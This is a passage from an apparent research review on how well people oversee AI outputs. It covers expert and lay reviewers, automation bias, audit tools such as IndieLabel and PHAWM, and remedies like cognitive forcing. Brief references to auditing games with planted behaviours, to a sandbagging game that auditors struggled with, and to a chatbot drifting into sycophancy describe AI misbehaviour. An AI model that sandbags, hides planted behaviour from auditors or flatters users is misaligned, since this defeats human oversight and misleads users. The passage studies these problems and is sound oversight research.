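The researchers suggest that such tools have done better in auditing games because a planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as a topic absent from the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. When Gemma misread "max" and "min", the cause was already in the prompt and nothing looked out of place. An auditor who has learned to trust a tool in these games may therefore trust it too much when explaining an ordinary model's mistakes.

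## Does expertise protect reviewers from wrong outputs?

Reviewers can be experts in the subject, in AI or in auditing, and each kind of expertise should help with a different part of the review. The table illustrates this with the pneumonia model in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of death.

| Expertise in | What it should help a reviewer do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | Recognise an implausible output | A physician knows that asthma doesn't protect people with pneumonia |
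| AI | Understand what a display measures and what it leaves out | A data scientist knows that the curve shows an association, which earlier treatment of asthmatic patients could explain |
| Auditing | Choose tests, check the tools and weigh conflicting evidence | An auditor looks for similar errors with other illnesses and asks whether they should stop a hospital from using the model |

A reviewer with one kind of expertise may lack the others. A physician may mistake the curve for a causal claim, and a data scientist may see nothing odd about it. Auditing experience doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch wrong outputs either, as the sandbagging game showed.

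### Teachers and wrong grades

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested subject experts on a familiar task. They showed each of 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a student's exercise in the teacher's own subject, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and asked the teacher to mark it. The exercise had five answers, and a list stated which were correct. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was.

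The researchers told about half of the teachers that the suggested mark of 5 came from a colleague, and told the rest that it came from an AI grading system. They then measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. A teacher who copied the 5 would be 3 points off.

| Suggested mark | Average error, "colleague" label | Average error, "AI" label | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
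| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 | +0.30 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.94 | 1.82 | −0.12 (not significant) |

When the suggestion was too harsh, the AI label increased the teachers' error by 0.30 points, or 22% of the 1.39-point error under the colleague label. This estimate is adjusted for teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.50 points, so the effect could be small or fairly large. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or 14%.

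When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, but the interval is wide (−0.63 to 0.41) and doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, when Goulas and colleagues analysed the harsh and lenient versions together, the label's effect differed significantly between them.

Teachers corrected the lenient marks poorly, whether the label attributed them to an AI or a colleague. Their own marks were off by almost 2 points on average, more than in the harsh version. Under the colleague label, the gap between the two versions was 0.55 points, larger than the effect of the AI label. Teachers may simply have been reluctant to give anyone a 2.

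These errors were easy to spot, because a teacher could find the fair mark by counting the correct answers. Goulas and colleagues argue that experts who miss such visible errors are even less likely to detect subtle ones. But the teachers had little reason to be careful, because no student's grade depended on the survey. It took a median of 7 minutes and earned a €0.50 donation to charity. Some teachers may also have disagreed that 8 or 2 was the fair mark, although the results held when the researchers moved the fair mark up or down by a point.

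The experiment can't show whether teachers distinguish good suggestions from bad, because every suggestion was wrong. A teacher who distrusted all suggestions, including correct ones, would have looked like an excellent reviewer. The experiment also had no group that marked the same exercise without a suggestion, so the results don't show how much the suggested 5 changed teachers' marks.

### Which teachers deferred to the AI

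For harsh marks, the AI label had the clearest effect among teachers who were under 51 (0.46 points), had a master's degree or doctorate (0.44), taught humanities (0.53) or reported high technological literacy (0.49). The effect was small and not significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference.

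There is only weak evidence that knowing about technology makes people worse at overseeing it. An effect can be significant in one group but not in another even when the difference between the groups is not significant, and Goulas and colleagues warn that some of the confidence intervals overlap. Participants also rated their own technological literacy, on a scale from −5 to +5, and the median was 4. The "high" group therefore consists of people who gave themselves nearly the top score, and some of them may know little about how AI grading works.

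Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted harsh marks because they thought the AI was competent. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for 73% of the AI label's effect and perceived responsibility for 47%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the two perceptions overlap. They explain the 73% by saying that the AI label went with higher perceived ability, which is inconsistent with their report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have rated the grader highly to justify keeping its mark.

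The teachers were unenthusiastic about AI grading. On the same −5 to +5 scale, they averaged −1.0 for willingness to let AI grade students and −1.3 for its ethical acceptability. Evidently, someone can doubt that AI should grade at all and still be influenced by the mark it suggests.

### Experts who reject good advice

Other research suggests that subject experts follow AI less than lay people do. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of how people judge feedback from tutors, cites evidence that non-experts are more likely to rely too much on AI because they are less able to tell whether an output is correct. The survey of automation bias discussed earlier is consistent with this.

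Experts can follow AI less often without noticing more of its errors. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by Logg, Minson and Moore that professional forecasters gave less weight to algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment likewise ignored most of the AI's useful corrections.

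A hypothetical example shows why researchers need to measure both. Three reviewers each see 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong.

| Reviewer | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay person who accepts 90% of everything | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Expert who accepts 60% of everything | 48 | 12 | 56 |
| Expert who recognises most errors | 76 | 6 | 90 |

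The first expert is no better than the lay person at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and makes fewer correct decisions overall. Counting only accepted errors would hide this, because expertise would appear to have protected both experts. In an audit, the first expert would dismiss 32 sound findings from an AI judge.

Subject knowledge may help people make better use of explanations. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) summarises an experiment in which Wang and Yin compared four kinds of explanation. None of the four improved the match between participants' trust and the AI's correctness when participants knew little about the subject, but two improved it modestly when they knew more. People who know the subject can check an explanation against their own knowledge, while others can judge only whether it sounds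 sensible.

Not all the evidence is favourable. In their review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis list domain knowledge among the factors that reduce appropriate reliance, based on one study by Morrison and colleagues. That study included wrong explanations, sometimes alongside correct predictions. A knowledgeable reader who spots a wrong explanation could reasonably doubt the prediction too, and reject a correct answer.

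Researchers also use "expert" loosely. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, it means someone who feels knowledgeable, whether or not they have professional expertise. Raees and Papangelis note that studies mostly measure people's skill with AI through self-reports. A finding that "experts" reject more advice may therefore partly reflect their confidence.

### How people with an AI background read explanations

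Knowledge of AI should help reviewers see what a display can and can't show. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues tested this in *The Who in XAI* (2024) by showing the same explanations to 96 students on a university AI course and 83 online workers with no knowledge of AI or programming. The two groups were similar in age and education.

Participants imagined they were stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots trying to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. The robots used the same algorithm and made the same moves, differing only in their commentary. The first gave reasons in ordinary sentences, the second just announced each move ("I will move right"), and the third output only unlabelled numbers.

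The numbers were Q-values, the algorithm's estimates of how much future reward each possible move will bring. The robot makes the move with the highest value. If the values for left and right were 1.2 and 3.4, it would go right, but the numbers would not show why the algorithm had learned a higher value for that move.

Participants ranked the robots on understandability, intelligence, friendliness, their confidence in them, and their willingness to give them a second chance after a failure. The robot that gave reasons ranked highest overall. AI students and online workers did not differ significantly in how they ranked it, but they disagreed about the other two robots. Across all five qualities, the students' odds of giving the number robot a higher rank were about 2.2 times those of the online workers.

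The students found the plain announcements easier to understand than the numbers, yet they ranked the robot that showed numbers as more intelligent than the one that made announcements. One student wrote that "under-the-hood math" made it seem more trustworthy. A small minority worked out that the numbers represented the value of different moves. Many others believed they could use the numbers to diagnose faults, even though they didn't know what the numbers meant.

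The online workers also associated numbers with intelligence, but for a different reason. They preferred the announcing robot to the number robot on every quality except intelligence, where they showed no clear preference. One explained, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

A similar effect occurs outside AI. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people in which jargon made scientific explanations harder to understand but more satisfying. Lay readers assumed the unfamiliar terms filled gaps in the explanation. An audit report full of technical metrics could reassure readers in the same way.

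Ehsan and colleagues say both groups had an unwarranted faith in numbers. This is slightly harsh on the students, because a developer who knows which Q-value belongs to which move can use the values to find where an algorithm misjudges its options. But the students were wrong to assume the display would be useful before they knew what it contained. The data scientists who felt they understood SHAP charts, but couldn't say what the score axis measured, made much the same mistake.

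The study recorded participants' impressions rather than their decisions, so it doesn't show that the students would have accepted more wrong outputs. Participants also had to rank the robots without ties. If students disliked the announcements, the number robot would rise in their rankings even if they thought no better of it. This matters especially for the intelligence rankings, where the two groups differed significantly on the announcing robot but not on the number robot.

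### Different displays mislead different people

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and could then switch. They switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. Written explanations misled people without AI experience the most, and 73% switched from a right answer to a wrong one after reading them. For people with AI experience, bar charts were the most misleading, and 59% switched from right to wrong after seeing them.

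AI experience therefore seems to have changed which display misled people most, but it did not stop them from being misled. Both percentages are far above the overall 34%, so they may come from small groups and should not be taken as typical. People with AI experience were also slightly less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong (47%, compared with 51% of the others).

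Bar charts are a standard way to show feature attributions, so people who work with AI have probably seen many of them. That familiarity could make them feel they don't need to check further. The experiment doesn't establish this cause, and experienced participants may have differed from the others in age, education or confidence.

Studies comparing how well people understand explanations have mixed results. In *Visual, Textual or Hybrid*, Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert (2021) showed expert and lay readers visual and written explanations of a model's predictions. The lay readers preferred the visual explanations but understood them significantly less well than the written ones, so a satisfaction survey would have favoured the format they were more likely to misread. Combining the two formats improved their understanding compared with visuals alone.

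*Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024), however, found that highly expert participants understood written explanations better than graphs, while non-experts showed no difference between the two. The paper suggests that people with moderate expertise may be the most easily persuaded by a graph, and may trust it too much. This is only a possible explanation for one study's results, but it would be worrying for audits if true, since many people who read a dashboard know enough to recognise a chart but not enough to question how the software produced it.

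The evidence that experts are more sceptical and that they over-read displays can both be right, because it concerns different kinds of expertise. Subject experts have their own view of the answer and tend to stick to it. People with AI training may have no view of the answer, but they recognise the display and can easily read more into it than it shows. A physician reading a medical model's SHAP chart may be in the first group, and a data scientist auditing the model is in the second. Neither tendency ensures that the reviewer will notice an error.

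### How little research there is on professionals

Few of the experiments on reliance could have detected a benefit of expertise. The 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested almost only novices, and 45% set tasks unrelated to what participants knew. About half list their use of lay people or irrelevant tasks as a limitation.

Sample size is part of the reason. These studies averaged 309 participants, a number that is easy to recruit on a website for paid online work but very hard to recruit among specialists. Suppose auditing experience reduces the share of wrong outputs that people accept from 30% to 20%. By a standard calculation, a study in which each person judges one output would need about 290 auditors and 290 other people for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Having each person judge more outputs would reduce the number of people needed but take more of each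 auditor's time.

The studies that recruited suitable people covered only part of what auditors do. The Greek teachers were experts in marking, but they had no training in checking an AI grader, and each saw only one of its marks. An auditor would normally see hundreds and might notice that the system was consistently too harsh. The AI students in Ehsan and colleagues' study were midway through their degrees and had no access to documentation or to the robots' software.

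None of the comparisons described here tests auditing expertise itself. The sandbagging game came closest to real audit work, but no untrained team examined the same models. The poor results could mean that specialist training helps little, or that the models were so hard to audit that untrained people would have done even worse.

A better test would give the same model to physicians, data scientists, specialist auditors and lay people, and plant a different fault for each kind of expertise. The faults might be a medically impossible association, a chart with a misleading scale, and a group of patients missing from the test data. If expertise helps reviewers find faults in their own field, physicians should be best at finding the first, data scientists the second and auditors the third. The researcher would also need to include sound models and correct charts, to check that the experts weren't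 just rejecting more of everything.

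## What do lay auditors contribute, and what support do they need?

Lay auditors sometimes notice faults that specialists miss. In 2020, Twitter users found that the company's photo-cropping software tended to favour white faces and women. Twitter had apparently tested the software for racial and gender bias and found none, according to Lam, Pan and colleagues in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*. When the company offered rewards in 2021 for finding harms in the same software, some successful entries came from people with no expertise in machine learning.

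*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) gives two reasons specialists miss such faults. They may lack the cultural knowledge or experience to recognise a harm, or the harm may arise only when people use the system in a way the specialists didn't foresee.

Much of the evidence for lay auditing consists of success stories. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) collected 15 cases in which ordinary users investigated harmful behaviour in systems such as image search, machine translation and credit scoring. The researchers looked for cases in which users had acted and left enough of a record to study, so the collection shows that users can find real faults, but not how often they miss faults or raise false alarms.

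Workshops have a similar weakness. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), 16 queer attendees of an AI conference spent 90 minutes auditing four imagined systems, including chatbots and a content moderation tool. They knew about AI but had no formal training in auditing. No specialist team examined the same scenarios, so we can't tell whether the participants found harms a technical audit would have missed.

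### Faults that lay auditors miss

In three workshops for *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026), 21 lay auditors examined a search engine that could rank Wikipedia articles either by matching keywords or by using a neural network to judge meaning. For the search "famous doctor", the neural ranker scored a perfect 1 on a standard measure of ranking quality and the keyword ranker scored 0.09. The researchers also showed participants a deliberately manipulated ranking to see whether they would catch the fault.

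Participants described many ways search results could affect people, but they did not detect manipulations when they used the neural ranker. Rezk and colleagues attribute this to participants trusting the ranker because it seemed competent. That fits the evidence on automation bias, though the manipulations may also have been hard to see from the results alone. Participants repeatedly asked to see the search engine's underlying documents and ranking logic. A specialist with that access could remove suspicious keywords from an article and check whether its rank fell.

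Lay auditors may also miss harms that users don't notice. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that current methods focus on bad experiences that people can report, and can overlook harms that develop as someone uses a personalised system. For example, a chatbot that gradually learns to agree with everything a user believes may be pleasant to use, giving the user no reason to complain.

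### How IndieLabel extends 20 opinions to thousands of comments

A company can easily dismiss one person's complaint about one output, but few people have time to label thousands of outputs. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents IndieLabel, a tool built to address this problem. It audits Perspective API, which many publishers use to score how toxic online comments are. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the steps in the audit.

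1. The auditor rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The sample covers the whole range, with extra comments near the border between toxic and non-toxic.
2. In about 30 seconds, IndieLabel trains a model that predicts how this auditor would rate a much larger set of comments.
3. The auditor picks a topic or creates one from a list of words.
4. IndieLabel draws a chart of the comments on that topic and highlights those where Perspective API's score differs from the auditor's predicted rating.
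5. The auditor reads some of these comments, selects examples and writes a report for the developer.

An audit of several topics takes about half an hour. In the public version, auditors can send their reports to a database of AI faults.

The second step uses collaborative filtering, the technique film websites use to recommend films based on the ratings of people with similar tastes. Here, it relies on the individual ratings many people gave when labelling the audited system's training data. The following simplified example uses ratings from 0 to 4.

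| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 | Comment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 0 | 3 | 1 | Not rated |
| Earlier rater A | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier rater B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The auditor agrees with rater A on the first three comments, so the model predicts that the auditor would also give comment 4 a 0. If Perspective API scores that comment as very toxic, IndieLabel highlights it.

Seventeen people without technical backgrounds used IndieLabel to audit Perspective API. They found problems that specialist audits had already reported, and some that had received little attention. For example, Perspective API was too lenient towards veiled forms of hate and too strict about slurs that marginalised groups have reclaimed. This is better evidence for lay auditing than success stories alone, because specialists had already audited the same system. But the study did not have specialists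 use IndieLabel, and they might have found the same new problems with it.

### What the auditor has to trust

The auditor has to trust that the predicted ratings match their own opinions, and modest prediction errors can make the chart very misleading. Suppose the auditor would disagree with Perspective API's toxicity verdicts on 200 of 2,000 comments. If the model wrongly predicts the auditor's verdict on 15% of comments, IndieLabel will highlight 170 of the 200 real disagreements and 270 comments on which the auditor and Perspective API agree. More than 60% of the highlighted comments would be false alarms.

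As with an AI judge's flags, auditors who read the highlighted comments can find the false alarms but not the 30 real disagreements that weren't highlighted. An auditor who reads only ten examples also can't be sure how large the problem is, because the other 430 remain unchecked.

Auditors with unusual views could face a worse problem. If few of the earlier raters share an auditor's opinions, the model may predict something close to the majority view. Perspective API learned from the same raters, so its scores may also be close to that view. The chart would then show agreement where the auditor would object. This error would mostly affect members of small communities, whose knowledge is one of the main reasons for using lay auditors.

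The initial 20 comments may also not cover the topic that matters most to the auditor. An auditor could rate ordinary insults much as other people do but rate a reclaimed slur very differently.

Stanford HAI reports that the researchers showed 20 ratings are enough to train an auditor's model in IndieLabel. However, a model that works well on average may still predict a particular auditor's ratings poorly. To check, the auditor could rate another 50 randomly chosen comments without seeing the model's predictions, then compare the ratings with the predictions. IndieLabel already lets auditors rate more comments to improve their model.

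### When auditors disagree

A lay auditor's report often contains both a claim about what the system does and a judgement that this is harmful. For example, an auditor might report that a filter wrongly removes posts in which disabled people use a slur about themselves. Anyone with access to the filter can test whether it removes these posts, but testing can't settle whether it should, because that is a question of values.

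IndieLabel's testers disagreed about a slur for people with an intellectual disability. Some objected only when people used it as an insult, while others didn't want it in their community at all. Averaging their ratings would have hidden this disagreement. If half the auditors rate a comment 0 and the other half rate it 4, the average is 2, a rating none of them gave. Michelle Lam, who led the project, wants developers to see such differences and decide explicitly how to handle them.

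A majority vote can be misleading. If a panel of ten includes one blind person, the other nine may not notice that an image description leaves out information a blind reader needs. A report should therefore list who objected and why, as well as how many.

*Beyond Bias Detection* found that people applied their own ideas of fairness consistently while taking account of the details of each scenario, so disagreement between auditors doesn't mean they are answering at random. Consistency is worth checking because an auditor who objects to a comment about one group but accepts the same comment about another may have misread one of the comments. A consistent auditor can still be wrong about how the system behaves, so someone has to test what the auditor reports about its behavior.

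### Turning a complaint into a report

WeAudit is a workflow and online platform designed to help users audit AI and make their findings useful to its developers. Rezk and colleagues describe WeAudit as a way for individual users to document harms in systems that generate images from text.

Suppose a user asks an image generator for a picture of a nurse and gets a woman. One picture proves very little, so the user could request 20 pictures of nurses and 20 of surgeons, compare the results, and discuss with other users whether any difference matters and to whom. A report with the exact prompts, all 40 images and the reasons for concern would let a developer try to reproduce the results.

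WeAudit's developers tested it with users for three weeks and interviewed practitioners who work on generative AI. They concluded that it helped users notice and reflect on possible harms, and describe them in ways that practitioners could act on. Practitioners can say in an interview whether a report looks useful, but a stronger test would follow the reports and count how many faults a company reproduced and fixed.

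AI agents can also draft reports, as they did for the 71 students in Park and colleagues' study. However, 30 of those students were studying computer science or AI and may have needed less help than most lay auditors.

Recruitment also affects what an audit finds. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) notes that companies often hire lay auditors through general websites for paid online work, which may not produce the best results. Few researchers have designed audit tools for particular communities, but the paper describes a case in which educators in Hawaiʻi helped design tools for finding cultural misrepresentation.

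### The PHAWM workbench

The Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies project (PHAWM) is a £3.5 million collaboration between seven British universities. In February 2026 it released a free, open-source workbench for people with little knowledge of AI, including those affected by an AI system's decisions. The organisation running the audit first describes the system in plain language and invites participants. The participants identify its good and bad effects, choose how to measure them, and decide whether the system meets their criteria. The organisation then collects the results and decides what to do (University of Glasgow, *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy*, 2026).

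Each participant sets their own criteria, so the same system can pass one person's audit and fail another's. Separate audits preserve these disagreements, but the organisation still chooses whom to invite and which complaints to act on. A hospital that invited only satisfied patients could get a reassuring result even if everyone used the tool properly.

*Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing*, by O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson, describes a methodology that includes a clickable diagram. Auditors use it to answer questions about whether the system makes predictions or generates content, and how much access they have to the system. The diagram uses the word "event" because O'Hara and colleagues consider "harm" too subjective. Auditors can rate an event's likelihood and size, and say whether its effect is good or bad. The researchers had not yet tested the diagram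 across different fields.

The university's announcement gives no usability results for the finished workbench. The closest evidence comes from the workshops where lay people helped design it. Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy*, asked 12 people to audit SPARRA, which predicts how likely patients in Scotland are to need emergency hospital admission within a year. Participants named possible harms fairly easily, though not very precisely. The harm they considered most important was that patients with poor access to resources might get inaccurate scores and therefore late diagnoses.

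Measuring this harm was much harder. Participants wanted to use income or employment to identify the affected patients, but SPARRA's data include neither. One proposal was to check whether patients with good and poor access had the same average score, but this could mislead, as an invented example shows.

| | Poor access | Good access |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 15% | 15% |
| Share later admitted | 25% | 15% |

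SPARRA would pass a comparison of average scores, because they are equal, even though it seriously underestimates the risk for patients with poor access. Comparing predictions with admissions in each group would expose the error, but could fail if patients with poor access often stay at home when they need a hospital, because the records would then understate how ill they are. A patient who has struggled to reach a hospital could think of this problem, which a statistician might miss.

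A larger study had similar results. *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants identified effects missing from existing lists of AI harms but needed help to measure them. The University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) adds that the 17 participants, who included patient representatives, teachers and parents, responded well to step-by-step prompts and examples of earlier measures. They also wanted a third option for effects that neither clearly passed nor clearly failed. The workbench announcement mentions only pass and fail.

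### What lay auditors and specialists need

Lay auditors need more help with measurement than specialists do. In the SPARRA workshops, they asked for definitions and examples of measures, a list of known harms to start from, and a simple display of results. They also need help judging whether an unfamiliar measure tests the harm they have in mind. Clear information about a model's limits may help them avoid unsupported conclusions. Participants in the 2026 study also wanted to know the system's purpose and who was running the audit, information that an outsider can't easily find.

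Specialists need help deciding what to look for. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people, for example, specialists in attacking AI systems contributed their methods, and disabled people helped decide which outputs were harmful. More than 100 disabled people took part in five workshops. The procedure for labelling outputs includes a way to handle disagreement.

For SPARRA, patients could describe the harm, and a statistician could propose a measure and check whether the data support it. The patients should then review the measure, with a few worked cases like the one above, before anyone runs the test. They may notice that it no longer covers the people they were worried about.

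## Which changes to tools and procedures improve reviewers' judgement?

No remedy has worked in every test. Making people think before they accept an AI's answer reduced over-reliance in one well-known experiment but failed in a recent medical trial. Several sensible procedures remain untested, and nearly all the experiments concern advice on single cases.

### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing makes people think for themselves before or while they see an AI's answer. It is meant to interrupt the habit of accepting the first plausible answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to consider an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

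Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, but on a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrates. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after giving an answer of their own, after waiting 30 seconds, or after clicking a button. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove.

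| | All meals | Meals on which the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Across all meals, forcing made almost no difference to the share of right answers. We can infer from the figures that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. Forcing therefore seems to have made people slightly more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly.

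A trial in medicine was less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told everyone that the AI had scored 96% in validation, then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before they listened. The other half classified each sound first, then saw the verdict and could change their answer.

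Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the group that judged first was right on 52% of the recordings, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, people who had judged first still agreed with it almost half the time. Their unassisted answers did not get significantly worse over the four blocks, so they must have abandoned many right answers after seeing the AI's.

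The trial doesn't establish that judging first is harmful, so it is safer to conclude only that it didn't help. The groups did not differ significantly over the trial as a whole, and the gap in the last block has a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 27 percentage points (calculated here from the paper's standard deviations). In that block, the researchers also paired each sound with an image from a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction, which may have confused people.

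Schlicker and colleagues also tested whether people noticed that the system as a whole was failing, a task closer to an audit. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned it unprompted, and when asked directly, only 18 said they had noticed. In the group that judged first, people's confidence in their own unassisted answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. The researchers suggest that the 96% figure may have led participants to doubt themselves instead of the system.

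The results may have differed because people could check the AI more easily in the first experiment. Anyone who looked carefully at the meal could see that the AI had left an ingredient off its list. The heart-sound AI gave a one-word verdict, so people had nothing comparable to check.

Having physicians judge a case before seeing the AI's assessment made little difference in another medical trial. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 US physicians written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's assessment first scored 85% and those who wrote their own first scored 82%, not a significant difference. The group that saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about 9%. But the AI alone scored about as well as the physicians did with its help (the paper gives the AI's score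 as both 87% and 90%), so the trial mostly tested whether people used good advice. It doesn't show whether judging first protects people from bad advice.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether making people answer questions about an AI's plan reduces overreliance on the AI. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, a second considered what would happen if a step in the plan changed, a third did both exercises, and a control group did neither. The assumptions group overrelied on the AI less often than the "what if" group. But no group differed significantly from the control group, so the abstract's claim that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced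 overreliance" is too strong.

The paper also reports conflicting results. In the raw results, the assumptions group judged the AI's work most accurately, but in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, it was the least accurate. Planted errors also made tasks harder in the raw results but easier in the model. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had accidentally swapped right and wrong judgements. In that case, the model would show that the assumptions exercise helped significantly. Until the researchers resolve this, the study is weak evidence for or against the exercise.

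### Telling people about a model's limits

Another approach is to tell people what a model does badly before they use it, so they know when to be careful. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 lay people in the UK after publicly registering their hypotheses. Each person saw 15 skin lesions with an AI's melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map, then rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was.

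Each of the five groups received a different introduction. One group saw no examples, one saw examples of confident predictions, one saw examples of unconfident predictions, and one saw an example of each. The fifth group also saw an example of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's output.

Only this demonstration of limits made much difference, and its effect was inconsistent. The researchers compared people's trust ratings and accuracy estimates with six measures of the AI's performance. The group that saw the demonstration differed significantly from the group with no examples in how closely trust ratings matched performance on three of the six measures, and in how closely accuracy estimates matched it on four. The match didn't improve as people saw more cases, which isn't surprising, because they didn't learn which predictions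 were right.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of 15 cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust ratings matched the AI's performance, and the introductions explained only another 3%. But part of this difference comes from how the researchers calculated the match. Suppose two people rate their trust at 70 out of 100 on every case. If the AI is right on ten of the first person's 15 cases and eight of the second's, the first person is about 3 points off and the second about 17. The case sets explained 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introductions another 5%.

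The experiment measured ratings and not decisions, so it doesn't show whether the demonstration would stop people from accepting wrong predictions.

### Showing uncertainty

Unlike a general warning, a display of the AI's uncertainty can show reviewers which outputs to doubt, provided the AI is less certain when it is more likely to be wrong.

For example, an AI judge might be right on 85 of 100 transcripts and mark 20 of its verdicts as uncertain. A reviewer who is right 65% of the time decides those 20 cases alone and accepts the judge's other 80 verdicts. If the 20 include 11 of the judge's 15 mistakes, the number of right verdicts rises from 85 to 89. If the judge marks verdicts at random, the 20 will include only about three mistakes, and the number falls to 81. The combined system that Jain and colleagues built for checking sentences worked on the same principle and was more accurate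 than the AI alone.

Just showing reviewers a confidence figure may achieve little. In one version of the meal experiment, people saw how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure, but they did no better than people who saw only the suggestion and explanation. A confidence figure is also little help when a model is often confident in wrong answers, as it was on Cohen and colleagues' logic questions.

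People also need to know what the figure measures. One of Ventura and colleagues' examples had a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 and a reliability score of 11. The low reliability score meant the image was unlike those the AI had learned from, so the 98 deserved little weight. Someone who didn't know this could easily mistake the 98 for near certainty. All five groups saw both scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reliability score helped.

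### Adapting help to the reviewer's trust

People who trust an AI too much need different help from people who trust it too little. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested tools that adapt to how much the user trusts the AI. Lay people answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

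When doctors had first disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

In later experiments, the tool gave reasons for its answer when users' trust was below 5 and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. The supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%, and the opposing ones reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. A compulsory ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced over-reliance. But telling distrustful people that the AI was "thinking" didn't help, and showing supporting explanations every time made doctors' decisions less accurate.

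These gains are for disagreements at the extremes of trust, and they were smaller across all disagreements. Each condition had only 20 or 30 people. Explanations can also change trust, so the low-trust decisions in different groups may have come from different kinds of people.

This method would be hard to use in an audit tool. Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer trust accurately from people's behaviour, so reviewers would have to keep rating their trust. Their participants also learned the right answer after every problem, which auditors rarely do. A bigger concern is that a reviewer's distrust may be justified. If an AI judge is unreliable, showing reviewers stronger arguments for its verdicts whenever they doubt it could lead them to accept more wrong verdicts.

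### Recording a verdict first

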